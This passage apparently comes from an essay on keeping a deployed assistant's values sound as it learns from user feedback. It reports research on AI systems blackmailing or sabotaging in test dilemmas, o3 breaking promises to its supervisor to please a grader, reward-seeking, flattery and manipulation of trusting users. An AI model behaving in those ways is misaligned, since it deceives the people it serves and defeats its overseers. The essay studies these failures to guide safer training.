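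*Value Drifts* (2025) measured values more directly, by tracking the distribution of stances a model takes on particular topics. After supervised training, the researchers applied three preference methods, including PPO and DPO, to UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and the stances hardly changed. This is consistent with the losses that Bhandari and colleagues found on HH-RLHF, since a model can become less likely to give a particular helpful answer without changing its position on a disputed topic. Two of LifeAlign's six datasets also come from HH-RLHF. If such data rarely changes a model's stances, keeping those stances through the sequence is not much of an achievement.

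### When a correction reverses an earlier update

None of these experiments tests the case where new feedback shows that an old lesson was a mistake. One can deduce a prediction from LifeAlign's formulas, but Li and colleagues report no result for this case.

Suppose an early update, u, taught the assistant to refuse questions about common painkillers. A pharmacist later confirms that the refusals were needless, and training proposes the exact reversal, −u. Because u is in the record of past updates, −u lies entirely within the protected directions. The overlapping part p is −u, and the remainder o is zero. Leaving denoising aside, the program admits:

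0 + 0.5 × (−u) = −0.5u

Half of the mistaken update remains. If the next round proposes the whole remaining correction, −0.5u, the program again admits half of it and leaves a quarter of the error. After a third round, an eighth is left. In general, the share remaining after k rounds is (1 − λ)^k, so at λ = 0.5 the error falls below 5% after five rounds. At λ = 0 it would never shrink.

Progress could be slower than this because the replay buffer may still contain the old refusals, which would work against the correction. Users may also complain less as refusals become rarer, leaving later rounds with less evidence. But few real corrections are exact reversals. LifeAlign allows any change at right angles to past updates in full, and training may find a way to answer the painkiller questions through such a change. Halving an update also need not halve the number of refusals. The calculation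 describes an extreme case, but it matters because a developer who has just found a mistake wants to undo it.

The same arithmetic applies to a good update. If an earlier update taught the assistant to be frank and founders' complaints produce an update that exactly reverses it, three rounds remove seven eighths of the earlier one. LifeAlign would delay the loss of frankness by as much as it delays the correction of the refusals. The delay is useful if someone reviews the complaints between rounds and removes those that ask for flattery. Without that review, persistent complaints override the earlier update in both cases, and the main difference is how long the error lasts.

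The projection may also give little protection against more ordinary damage. Before the sixth dataset, the record holds five past updates, which span at most five directions among many thousands. If later updates are nearly at right angles to earlier ones, as the gradients were in the experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, the projection has very little overlap to reduce. Harmlessness updates could then pass through it almost unchanged and still weaken helpfulness. LifeAlign's results varied with λ, so its updates must have overlapped somewhat, but Li and colleagues do not report how much.

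### Telling an old value from an old mistake

A method that uses only the weights cannot distinguish an update that taught a needless refusal from one that taught a necessary refusal, because the updates' age, size and direction do not show which was right. That information has to come from outside, for example from the pharmacist who checked the painkiller answer or from the accounts of a business that followed the assistant's advice.

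If a reviewer judged u to be a mistake, a developer with that information could modify LifeAlign by deleting u from the record of past updates and removing the corresponding refusals from the replay buffer. LifeAlign would then apply the correction −u in full, unless it overlapped with other protected updates. But each of LifeAlign's updates covers a whole dataset. If one update taught the assistant to refuse both safe questions about painkillers and requests for a dangerous dose, deleting it would leave both kinds of refusal unprotected. The developer would need smaller updates and a record of the examples and reasons behind each.

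Some preferences that seem to conflict apply in different contexts, and a model that learns when each applies can keep both. A founder rehearsing a speech may reasonably want encouragement, while one about to borrow money needs to hear that every sale loses two dollars. Chen, Sun and colleagues make a similar point about values that differ between cultures, where a single average would serve nobody well.

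They also suggest possibly ranking safety constraints above other preferences, and storing those constraints in frozen layers while lighter adapters are trained for helpfulness. This would protect the assistant's necessary refusals from impatient users. It would also protect any needless refusals that the developer had classified as safety rules, so the method also needs a way to correct entries in the ranking.

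Research on such conflicts is at an early stage. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists combining conflicting preferences as an open problem and calls the interaction between preference learning and continual learning "largely unexplored". Chen, Sun and colleagues found no dedicated benchmark for continual alignment that includes conflicts between norms. Researchers could build one by teaching a model a sound preference in one update and a mistaken one in another, then sending equally strong complaints against both. To pass, a method would have to keep the sound preference and give up the mistaken one, which would require evidence beyond the complaints themselves.

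## From many separate judgments to one general disposition

Suppose reviewers have supplied the missing evidence. A pharmacist has confirmed which refusals were needless, an accountant has overruled the complaints about accurate criticism, and the developer has mixed the corrected feedback with older examples. According to the third premise, training on this collection gives the assistant a better general disposition than training on each reaction as it arrived. The replay experiments mostly tested whether a model keeps what it has learned, but a general disposition must also carry over to situations the examples didn't cover.

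Even when feedback is correct, the assistant could learn different lessons from it. It could learn only the specific cases, so that it answers questions about painkillers and criticises business plans but otherwise behaves as before. It could learn the principle behind them, perhaps that people should get accurate information even when it is unwelcome. Or it could learn to work out which answers the person or program grading it will rate highly, and give those. All three can produce the same answers during training.

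### How a reward for playfulness produced goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that spread well beyond the setting where the company had rewarded it. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. OpenAI trained its models to adopt this personality using a reward that, unknown to the company, gave high scores to metaphors about goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. When OpenAI investigated again after GPT-5.4, it found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

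The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins also rose in samples without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion, though from a much lower base.

Stored data probably helped the habit last. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model's own answers are used in later supervised training, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. A replay buffer could preserve a bad habit in the same way. Keeping only the highest-scoring answers would not help if the scoring program gives higher scores to answers that show the habit.

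Combining many datasets might not have helped much either, because the reward favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, that discouraged mentions of goblins.

### Traits that accompany a rewarded answer

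Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. For any trait that one can identify from the question and answer alone, the change in its average level after a training step is:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) = average of (ω × s) − average of s

Here s is how much of the trait an answer shows, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The averages cover answers from the model before the step. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait in a population.

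Suppose the assistant refuses 60% of questions about painkillers. Another 30% of its responses are plain answers without a warning about the daily limit, and 10% are plain answers with one. Feedback against refusals makes every plain answer 1.5 times as likely and every refusal two thirds as likely. If s is 1 for a plain answer without a warning and 0 for anything else, then:

ΔT = 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.15

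The share of answers that give the go-ahead without a warning rises from 30% to 45%, although no user objected to warnings. No one could spot this problem from a single complaint, but a pharmacist who read a batch of plain answers might notice the missing warnings and select better examples. This is a reason to collect feedback before training on it.

In a simulation with a fixed set of possible answers, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only the quality of an answer. An unrewarded trait became more common when it tended to accompany good answers and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. They also trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how much wrong suggestions influenced the model. But calculating ω requires the model produced by the step, so the equation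 is better suited to auditing an update than to predicting one. The developer also has to think of the trait before measuring it.

### Emergent misalignment

Soubki and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may contribute to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found this in models they had trained to write insecure code. Later work suggests that such training brings out a harmful persona that shapes the model's behaviour in general.

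In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training a model to give inaccurate or unsafe answers about health. They then tested it on health questions and on its general behaviour. They gave the same harmful training to a version that had already been trained with reinforcement learning to show good traits, such as truthfulness and caution about risks. The table shows the change in each score, on a scale where 1 is best.

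| Test | No earlier reinforcement learning | After rewards for good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

In the model without earlier reinforcement learning, the average loss was slightly larger outside medicine than within it. The version rewarded for good traits also became worse at medicine, but the damage spread much less. Those rewards may not explain all of the difference, since the comparison model had no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a lot of ordinary reinforcement learning might also have made that model more resistant.

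Pacchiardi and colleagues cite emergent misalignment and the goblins as cases where changing one tendency affected another that seemed unrelated. A developer therefore cannot judge a batch of feedback about business plans only by how it changes the chat assistant's responses to business plans. But a request for gentler criticism is much milder than unsafe medical advice, and may not have such a dramatic effect.

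### When good examples teach too little

Anthropic has reported the opposite problem, in which good behaviour did not extend far beyond the cases used in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where a model with a strong goal could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials.

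The team first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas very similar to those in the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour still fell only to 15%. Selecting the responses with the preference model that Anthropic used in ordinary training worked even worse. Developers who filter a buffer with a model that predicts which answers people prefer may run into the same problem.

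To generate responses for the next version of the data, the team added instructions about values such as honesty and respect for human decisions, then removed those instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but now it more often explained why. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

A different dataset achieved the same result with 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. In it, users faced ethical dilemmas and asked for advice, so the assistant never had to choose an action of its own. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, while training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits.

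The advice worked only after Claude revised each of its draft answers using the relevant section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without these revisions, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time. The revisions may have improved more than the reasons given in the answers, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain several of their results. But the experiment is good evidence that a large set of correct verdicts can be a poor way to teach a value.

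Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, similarly writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Goblin metaphors spread easily when good conduct did not, possibly because a model can put a goblin metaphor into almost any answer, but has to recognise that a principle applies before acting on it. For example, a founder's weak plan and a patient's risky decision to stop a medicine may both call for frankness, but descriptions of the two would share few words.

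A model's earlier training also affects which principle it draws from new examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of the models' values before training them on the usual examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. The same corrected complaints might therefore make one assistant franker in general and teach another only to criticise business plans.

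For the chat assistant, these results support recording a reason with each verdict. While the complaint is held, the pharmacist could write that the two painkillers are safe together within their daily limits, and that the refusal left the user to guess. The accountant could explain that encouragement would have cost the founder money. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether waiting helps, but updating the model immediately after each verdict would leave no time to write and check such explanations.

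### Rewarding the trait itself

Jagadeesh and colleagues provide the most direct support for the third premise. They wrote descriptions of fifteen good traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate conversations that tested these traits in twelve fields, from health to engineering. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good answer. The team then replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with this material and compared the result with a model trained on the ordinary mix alone with the same amount of computing.

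The model with the added material did better on 44 of 53 other tests of its behaviour, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and three tests showed a significant decline. Another version, which received trait training only in conversations about health, improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on programming tasks with no honest solution rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

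A control experiment showed that the conversations alone did not produce these gains. The team kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This version did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the version with trait rewards improved on seven. In one published example, a user plans to stop taking a benzodiazepine, the drug class that includes alprazolam, and asks only for calming films. The comparison model recommended films. The trait-trained model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urged the user to seek medical advice and then suggested some films.

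A thumbs-up is probably closer to a reward for general helpfulness than to criteria written for a specific trait. If so, thousands of clicks across many subjects would provide variety without specifying which trait the model should learn from them.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

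### Variety can favour pleasing the grader

Mixing may have a drawback that tests of forgetting would not detect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and aims for that.

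Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training steps. If every step concerns medicines, a habit specific to medicines can improve at every step. If the steps cover 1,000 subjects equally, each subject gets only ten, so a habit specific to one subject has little chance to develop. A strategy that earns reward in every subject still benefits from all 10,000 steps. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests that with enough variety, reward-seeking can become the dominant strategy even if the model rarely reasons that way at first.

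Honesty also works across subjects, so variety should favour it, provided that honest answers earn the reward. Suppose a buffer holds 1,000 comparisons, and users preferred the honest answer in 900 and flattery in the other 100. A rule of honesty predicts 900 of these choices, but a rule of pleasing the user predicts all 1,000. If a reviewer corrects the 100 flattering choices, honesty predicts all 1,000 and pleasing the user predicts only 900. But a third rule, giving the reviewer whatever they want, also predicts all 1,000, so careful review can remove the advantage of flattering users without giving honesty any advantage over pleasing the reviewer.

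Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish the two. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. For each version, they trained two copies on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

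| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was far more honest than the early one when it believed the grader valued honesty, so an ordinary test with an honest grader could have made the late version look better. On 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader over other authorities on matters of style, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others.

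This also makes the gains from trait training harder to interpret. A model that had learned honesty would do well on many of those 53 tests, but so might a model that had learned what the test writers want. Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied examples may not remove reward-seeking, because training cannot penalise reward-seeking that produces the right answers.

The problem may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, an independent researcher writing as vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training might favour, and calls it far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting may also help. With this technique, the training instructions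 explicitly allow a behaviour that the reward happens to favour, so the model can earn the reward without acting against its instructions.

The o3 experiments also used graders for tasks such as programming, so they don't show that training on user ratings has the same effect. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might aim to satisfy users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. But for the chat assistant, a habit of satisfying users would be enough to bring back the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o.

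### Value systematisation

The training described so far changes a model's behaviour without requiring it to reflect on its values. A more capable system might also read its stored feedback, look for contradictions and write down general lessons. This could lead to what the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. People sometimes do this too, for example by starting with ordinary rules against lying and stealing and then deciding that these are really ways of increasing happiness. The new principle may agree with the old rules in familiar cases but permit a useful lie that the old rules forbid.

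Consolidation might encourage this because its purpose is to draw lasting lessons from many separate events. Suppose the assistant reviews notes with instructions to answer medicine questions plainly, respect requests for brevity and let founders make their own decisions. It could summarise all three as "respect the user's choices". This is reasonable, but the user who was about to stop taking a benzodiazepine had also made a choice. If the next update trained the summary into the weights, the assistant might recommend films and leave out the warning.

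Consolidation could make such a conclusion permanent and pass it on to every user of a model with the same weights. The brain's selective consolidation offers little guidance, because a memory can help predict new events without supporting a good value.

This is far from certain to happen. A model can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and developers may train it not to question its instructions. Even a model that drops a poor subgoal might never question its deeper values in the same way. Researchers disagree about how likely such reflection is, and no published experiment appears to show value systematisation during consolidation in a deployed language model.

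Some systematisation would also be welcome, since a general disposition is supposed to connect cases that look different. In the rewriting step in *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude reviewed answers against written principles it had not chosen, and this limited form of reflection led to better behaviour. A developer could keep a similar limit by having the model propose a general lesson in plain text and letting a person reject or narrow it before training.

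### What the two complaints could teach

The table lists some rules the assistant might draw from the complaints about refusals and criticism. It shows which complaints each rule fits, before and after the reviewers correct them. The last column applies each rule to a new case, in which a writer is proud of an article that rests on a false claim.

| Possible rule | Complaints as they arrived | Complaints after review | Response to the writer |
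|---|---|---|---|
| Answer painkiller questions and praise business plans | Fits both kinds | Fits only the medicine complaints | No guidance |
| Please the user | Fits both kinds | Fits only the medicine complaints | Praises the article |
| Answer painkiller questions and criticise weak business plans | Fits only the medicine complaints | Fits both kinds | No guidance |
| Give people accurate information, even if it is unwelcome | Fits only the medicine complaints | Fits both kinds | Points out the false claim |
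| Give the grader what the grader wants | Fits both kinds | Fits both kinds | Depends on who the model thinks is grading |

Review makes a large difference because it rules out pleasing the user as the general lesson and makes it possible for the model to learn the intended principle. The needless refusals and the flattery then turn out to share a fault, since both withhold information the person needs. If a developer wrote that reason into the examples and included other subjects, such as the writer's article, the model would have a better chance of learning the principle as well as the cases.

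The principle still needs limits. An assistant that applied it without exception might tell someone in distress how large an overdose would be fatal. The training set's examples of necessary refusals should therefore include reasons too.

More feedback of the same kind could not rule out the last rule in the table, because that rule fits the complaints both before and after review. To detect it, a developer would have to change what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and check whether the model still tells the writer about the false claim.

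## Holding feedback outside the weights: admission, testing and reversal

A developer who wants to correct complaints, attach reasons to them and look for unwanted lessons needs somewhere to store the feedback while doing so, and a way to undo the update if it still goes wrong. Researchers have built or proposed most of the parts, but no published system appears to take value feedback through all of these steps in a general-purpose model. An important difference between the designs is whether the model can read the feedback while it is stored.

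### Logs and live memories

Suppose the chat assistant's developer stores founders' complaints about frank reviews in a database that only its staff can open. The complaints don't affect the assistant until someone trains it on them. If the assistant instead searches the database before it answers, the database acts as a live memory, and a note that founders prefer encouragement can soften the next review before anyone trains on it.

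Developers should therefore check a note more carefully when it can affect more people's conversations. A mistaken note that one founder likes short answers does limited harm, but a line in the system prompt affects every user at once, like a change to shared weights.

### Notes about one user

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a method in which an agent looks up short notes about the user before it acts. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, the agent asks the user. When the user corrects a mistake, a language model checks whether the correction contains a lasting preference, discards remarks such as "Thank you", and summarises the rest. If the summary closely resembles an existing note, the program replaces that note with a merged version. Otherwise it adds a new note, which the agent can use for the next request.

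Liang and colleagues tested the method on simulated users in a household robot task and an online shop. Halfway through, they changed the users' preferences and let the agents learn again. The table shows how often each agent chose correctly in tests after each round of learning.

| Agent | Robot, original preferences | Robot, changed preferences | Shop, original preferences | Shop, changed preferences |
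|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the change, the robot that only asked questions did worse than one with no memory. Its old notes left nothing ambiguous, so it stopped asking and kept fetching the wrong drink. A stored preference can therefore do harm once it is outdated, so a buffer needs some way to detect when that happens.

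The argument for acting on feedback immediately is strong when the feedback concerns tastes. Liang and colleagues show that if a user's preferences change K times, requests are unambiguous, and each correction reveals the right choice, an agent that updates after each mistake makes at most about K mistakes because of the changes. An agent that never accepts corrections can keep making mistakes indefinitely.

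But a favourite drink is whatever the user says it is, and the simulated users always knew theirs. PAHF's filter checks whether feedback is personal and informative, not whether acting on it would be good for the user. It would probably accept a founder's request for more encouraging reviews of a business plan as readily as a request for shorter ones. The founder can decide how long the reviews should be, but may be wrong about whether the plan makes money.

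### Instructions written from reward data

Another kind of text buffer combines feedback from many conversations into one set of instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *GEPA*, argue that language is often a richer medium for learning than weight updates based on a bare reward number. Their program improves a system prompt as follows:

1. One model attempts a batch of tasks using the current prompt.
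2. Another model reads the prompt, the answers and their rewards, and rewrites the prompt.
3. The program runs the same batch with the new prompt. If the average reward has risen, it tests the prompt on separate tasks and adds it to a pool.
4. It picks a prompt from the pool, favouring those that scored best on many of the separate tasks, and starts again.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used GEPA to find out what a faulty reward would teach. One of their three settings resembles the experiments in which Williams and colleagues trained models to manipulate a vulnerable minority. Simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, such as that new streetlights were watching them. Summaries of earlier chats showed whether each user checked AI advice or followed it blindly. The reward favoured sensible answers to the sceptical users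 and agreement with the trusting ones.

GEPA's prompts often spelled out the resulting strategy. One instructed the model to debunk the suspicions of users who consulted professionals and to validate those of users who acted "without review". Models trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward rarely mentioned this distinction in their written reasoning. Someone reading a GEPA prompt could spot the problem before release, even if the average satisfaction score was high.

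Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the harmful instructions and keep the rest. The score on the faulty reward fell, but the answers improved by the standard the researchers cared about. Trying out changes in text also takes fewer attempts at the tasks. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many before it stopped improving.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. In most runs, the researchers explicitly told the optimiser to look for exploitable rewards, although a further test suggested that the prompts were easier to monitor even without this hint. They also told the model that cleaned the prompts which strategy to remove. Finally, they chose strategies that a model can carry out without written reasoning, which puts monitoring of that reasoning at a disadvantage.

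A model can also misbehave under a prompt that doesn't tell it to. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph's summary of an earlier version, reports that leftover wording sometimes still caused the unwanted behaviour after the main instruction was gone. If a model already misbehaves without instructions, the optimiser may not add any. An assistant that already flatters founders could so earn high ratings under a prompt that never mentions flattery. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also distinguishes a readable text from the behaviour it induces, and a developer has to examine both.

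The optimisers can also fail. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) found that GEPA lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 23.8% to 13.5% when it started from a defective prompt. Optimisers can also produce prompts so bloated that few reviewers would read them closely every week. *PrefPO*, which improves prompts from pairwise preferences, was partly a response to other optimisers producing prompts up to 14.7 times their original length or with a third of the content repeated.

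### A core that changes slowly

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a framework that combines memory with training. A working memory holds the current conversation, a long-term memory keeps facts and experiences from earlier ones, and a core model does the reasoning. The system saves and retrieves memories during use. Occasionally, after gathering enough experience, it replays stored memories and trains the core model on what generalises from them. Dorovatas and colleagues expect less forgetting because the weights change rarely, but they offer no experiment.

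The model uses their long-term memory while deployed, so a stored lesson can change its behaviour before the weights change. For instance, they suggest storing users' corrections of false statements to improve later answers, which works if the corrections are right. They also recommend consolidating from compressed records, and would let the system compress or delete a memory once the core model has absorbed it. This may suit skills, but anyone who reviews or reverses a lesson from founders' complaints needs the original records. A developer could keep those records in a log that the model cannot read, subject to the privacy limits on any store of conversations.

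*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, July 2026) describes a design with a stricter separation, intended for robots in places such as hospitals, where an auditor certifies a particular agent. A fixed file defines the certified identity, and a program computes a hash of it, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. The robot's experiences go into a separate log, from which another program derives facts. If a grip of 15 newtons failed on glass cups three times and 25 newtons succeeded twelve times, the program recommends 25 newtons, with a confidence of 0.83 based on 15 observations and a link to the evidence. The same log always produces the same facts.

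In a synthetic test, a planner that used these facts, after adjusting their success rates for uncertainty, made 79.8% fewer unproductive attempts than one without memory. The fingerprint stayed the same even though the robot now grips cups differently, but only because the program that computes it never reads the learned facts. An assistant built this way could learn from a thousand ratings that praise succeeds with founders and start flattering them without any change to its certified identity. The fixed file is a useful standard for checking the learned facts, but Qin and colleagues' fingerprint does not check them against it.

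### From a complaint to a new checkpoint

The process below combines these designs with methods that companies already use. The full sequence is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it.

1. Record the reaction with its source. The entry includes the conversation, the date, the account and the version of the model. Qin and colleagues keep a similar log for a robot's actions. They assume that nobody has tampered with it, so a developer of a public assistant would have to add checks for coordinated accounts.

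2. Group reactions by the behaviour they concern. Qin and colleagues group events by skill, object and surroundings, but their program skips free text. Putting a complaint under "refused a safe medicine question" takes a person or a language model to interpret it, and that interpretation can be wrong.

3. Check each group against written principles. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude revise training answers this way. Qin and colleagues propose, as future work, that facts written by a language model should stay in a "pending review" state, hidden from the robot, until a person approves them. Applying such a gate to users' complaints is an inference, and this is where the pharmacist and the accountant would do their work.

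4. Try the change in removable form. Biddulph and Carroll's experiments support testing it as text, and Kongsilp's nightly training shows that a program can put selected lessons into an adapter. The developer would do this on a copy of the assistant that no customer uses.

5. Test the candidate. Cursor tests each checkpoint before release, but mostly on programming. Tests for this correction would include safe medicine questions, questions that still call for a refusal, and subjects nobody had complained about.

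6. Release it to a few users. Cursor and OpenAI both run A/B tests. OpenAI's experience suggests that experts should judge a sample of the answers as well.

7. Merge the change or discard it. Dorovatas and colleagues support infrequent training of the core model, but warn that merging adapters remains difficult and that low-rank updates can worsen forgetting. The merged model therefore needs its own round of tests.

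8. Keep the old checkpoint and the records. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update because it still had the previous version.

Testing an instruction in text, such as "answer safe questions about common medicines, and include the daily limit", shows the developer whether the wording produces good answers. It doesn't show what the model would learn from training on those answers, which could spread to other topics as the goblins did. An adapter trial comes closer to the final update. One reply to *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* suggests connecting the text and adapter trials by training a model to behave without the cleaned prompt as it did with it. The Cortex experiments used much the same technique for facts.

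### How much should ever reach the weights

Some AI safety researchers want deployed models to do as much of their learning as possible in text that people can read and edit. They want future systems to resemble today's coding agents, which save lessons in ordinary files and have to open those files to use them, so a person can find a bad lesson and delete it. These researchers also think early choices may last, because companies that build their tools around readable notes will need a good reason to abandon the notes.

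Biddulph and Carroll do not expect text to be enough for everything. A single prompt cannot hold every useful strategy, and in two of their three settings no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. One compromise would be to write the updates that matter most for safety as text and use training for the rest. Text also carries a risk, because anyone, including an AI agent, can copy a file containing a harmful persona far more easily than a model's weights.

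In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that open-ended learning requires changes to the weights. He imagines training a language model on data without any trace of linear algebra, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. He predicts it could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. The concepts build on each other, so a reader who has not grasped matrices cannot make sense of eigenvectors. The model has to work out these concepts again for each token it produces, in a fixed number of processing steps. Its own notes would be no easier to understand than the textbooks. A student who works through the same books for months changes her brain as she goes, so she can later understand pages that meant nothing to her at the start.

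One commenter objected that a model's written reasoning carries the results of one pass into the next, so the number of steps is not really fixed. With enough training, a model might learn to write explanations it can absorb quickly. Byrnes replied that such an explanation is just another textbook. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote.

The dispute matters less for value updates, because Byrnes is writing about knowledge and skill. The assistant already has every concept it needs to answer a question about painkillers, and a sentence can express the correction. Space is not much of a problem either. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post by HunterJay, argues that notes and documentation can replace weight updates for most practical work. In its example, a model with room for a million tokens reserves half for its current task and writes 10,000 tokens of notes a day, so the notes fit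 for 50 days. By then, a new model may be able to take them over and compress them. Lessons about values would probably fill the space much more slowly.

Lessons about a core disposition can also be hard to retrieve when they are stored as text. If the assistant looks up notes by similarity, a lesson about weak business plans may not come up when a patient describes a risky decision. Dorovatas and colleagues note that, for memory in general, networks generalise better than raw records but make selective deletion harder. Putting the principle in every conversation avoids the search, but they also note that models reason less reliably as the context grows. So text seems better for personal tastes, urgent corrections and trials, and the weights may be better for a general lesson that has passed its tests.

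Developers who train a deployed model every day could add a small amount of character training before each redeployment, as some researchers who favour storing feedback as text suggest. Character training uses examples of the personality and values the developer intends, so it acts as a replay of values instead of facts. The idea is plausible because Jagadeesh and colleagues found that a model trained on good traits was less affected by later harmful training, but it is unknown whether a small daily amount would be enough. Ordinary safety examples did little to stop the manipulation in experiments by Williams and colleagues, so developers would still have to test for the specific harm.

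### Testing a model that will change again

Pacchiardi and colleagues write that a developer should ideally test a learning system after every change, but this is not feasible when changes are frequent and differ between users. A buffer makes such testing more feasible for shared weights because there are fewer versions to test. Cursor's five-hour loop could produce about 34 versions a week, while weekly consolidation produces one. Personal notes are still hard to test, because a million users with different notes have, in effect, a million slightly different assistants.

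Testing each version separately can also miss a slow decline. Suppose the developer accepts any weekly update that reduces refusals of dangerous requests by no more than 1%. If every update reduces them by the full 1%, about 59% of the original refusals (0.99^52) remain after a year. Comparing each candidate with the original release as well as last week's version would reveal the loss.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to study trajectories, meaning how a system's abilities and tendencies change as it learns. They propose a sandbox in which copies of the system go through long periods of simulated use. One copy of the assistant might meet impatient patients and another might meet founders who reward praise, with each simulated user reacting to what the assistant does. At regular intervals, the evaluator switches learning off and measures honesty, refusals and skill. Repeating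 this over many runs gives an estimate of which abilities and tendencies the assistant can end up with, and how often.

The same runs can train a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts the system's later behaviour from its current state and next inputs. Before training on a batch of complaints, a developer could use the monitor to estimate how the batch would change the system's behaviour. The monitor should also report the uncertainty of its forecasts and flag feedback that looks like an attack. Support for this approach is so far limited to a narrower case, in which a statistical model predicted how a language model's behaviour would shift as evidence built up in its context.

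Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that such forecasts will always be possible. They mainly worry about chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose the gap between the forecast and the real assistant doubles with every update. An initial gap of 0.1% passes 10% at the seventh update. If the developer measures the starting state ten times more precisely, the gap still passes 10% at the tenth update.

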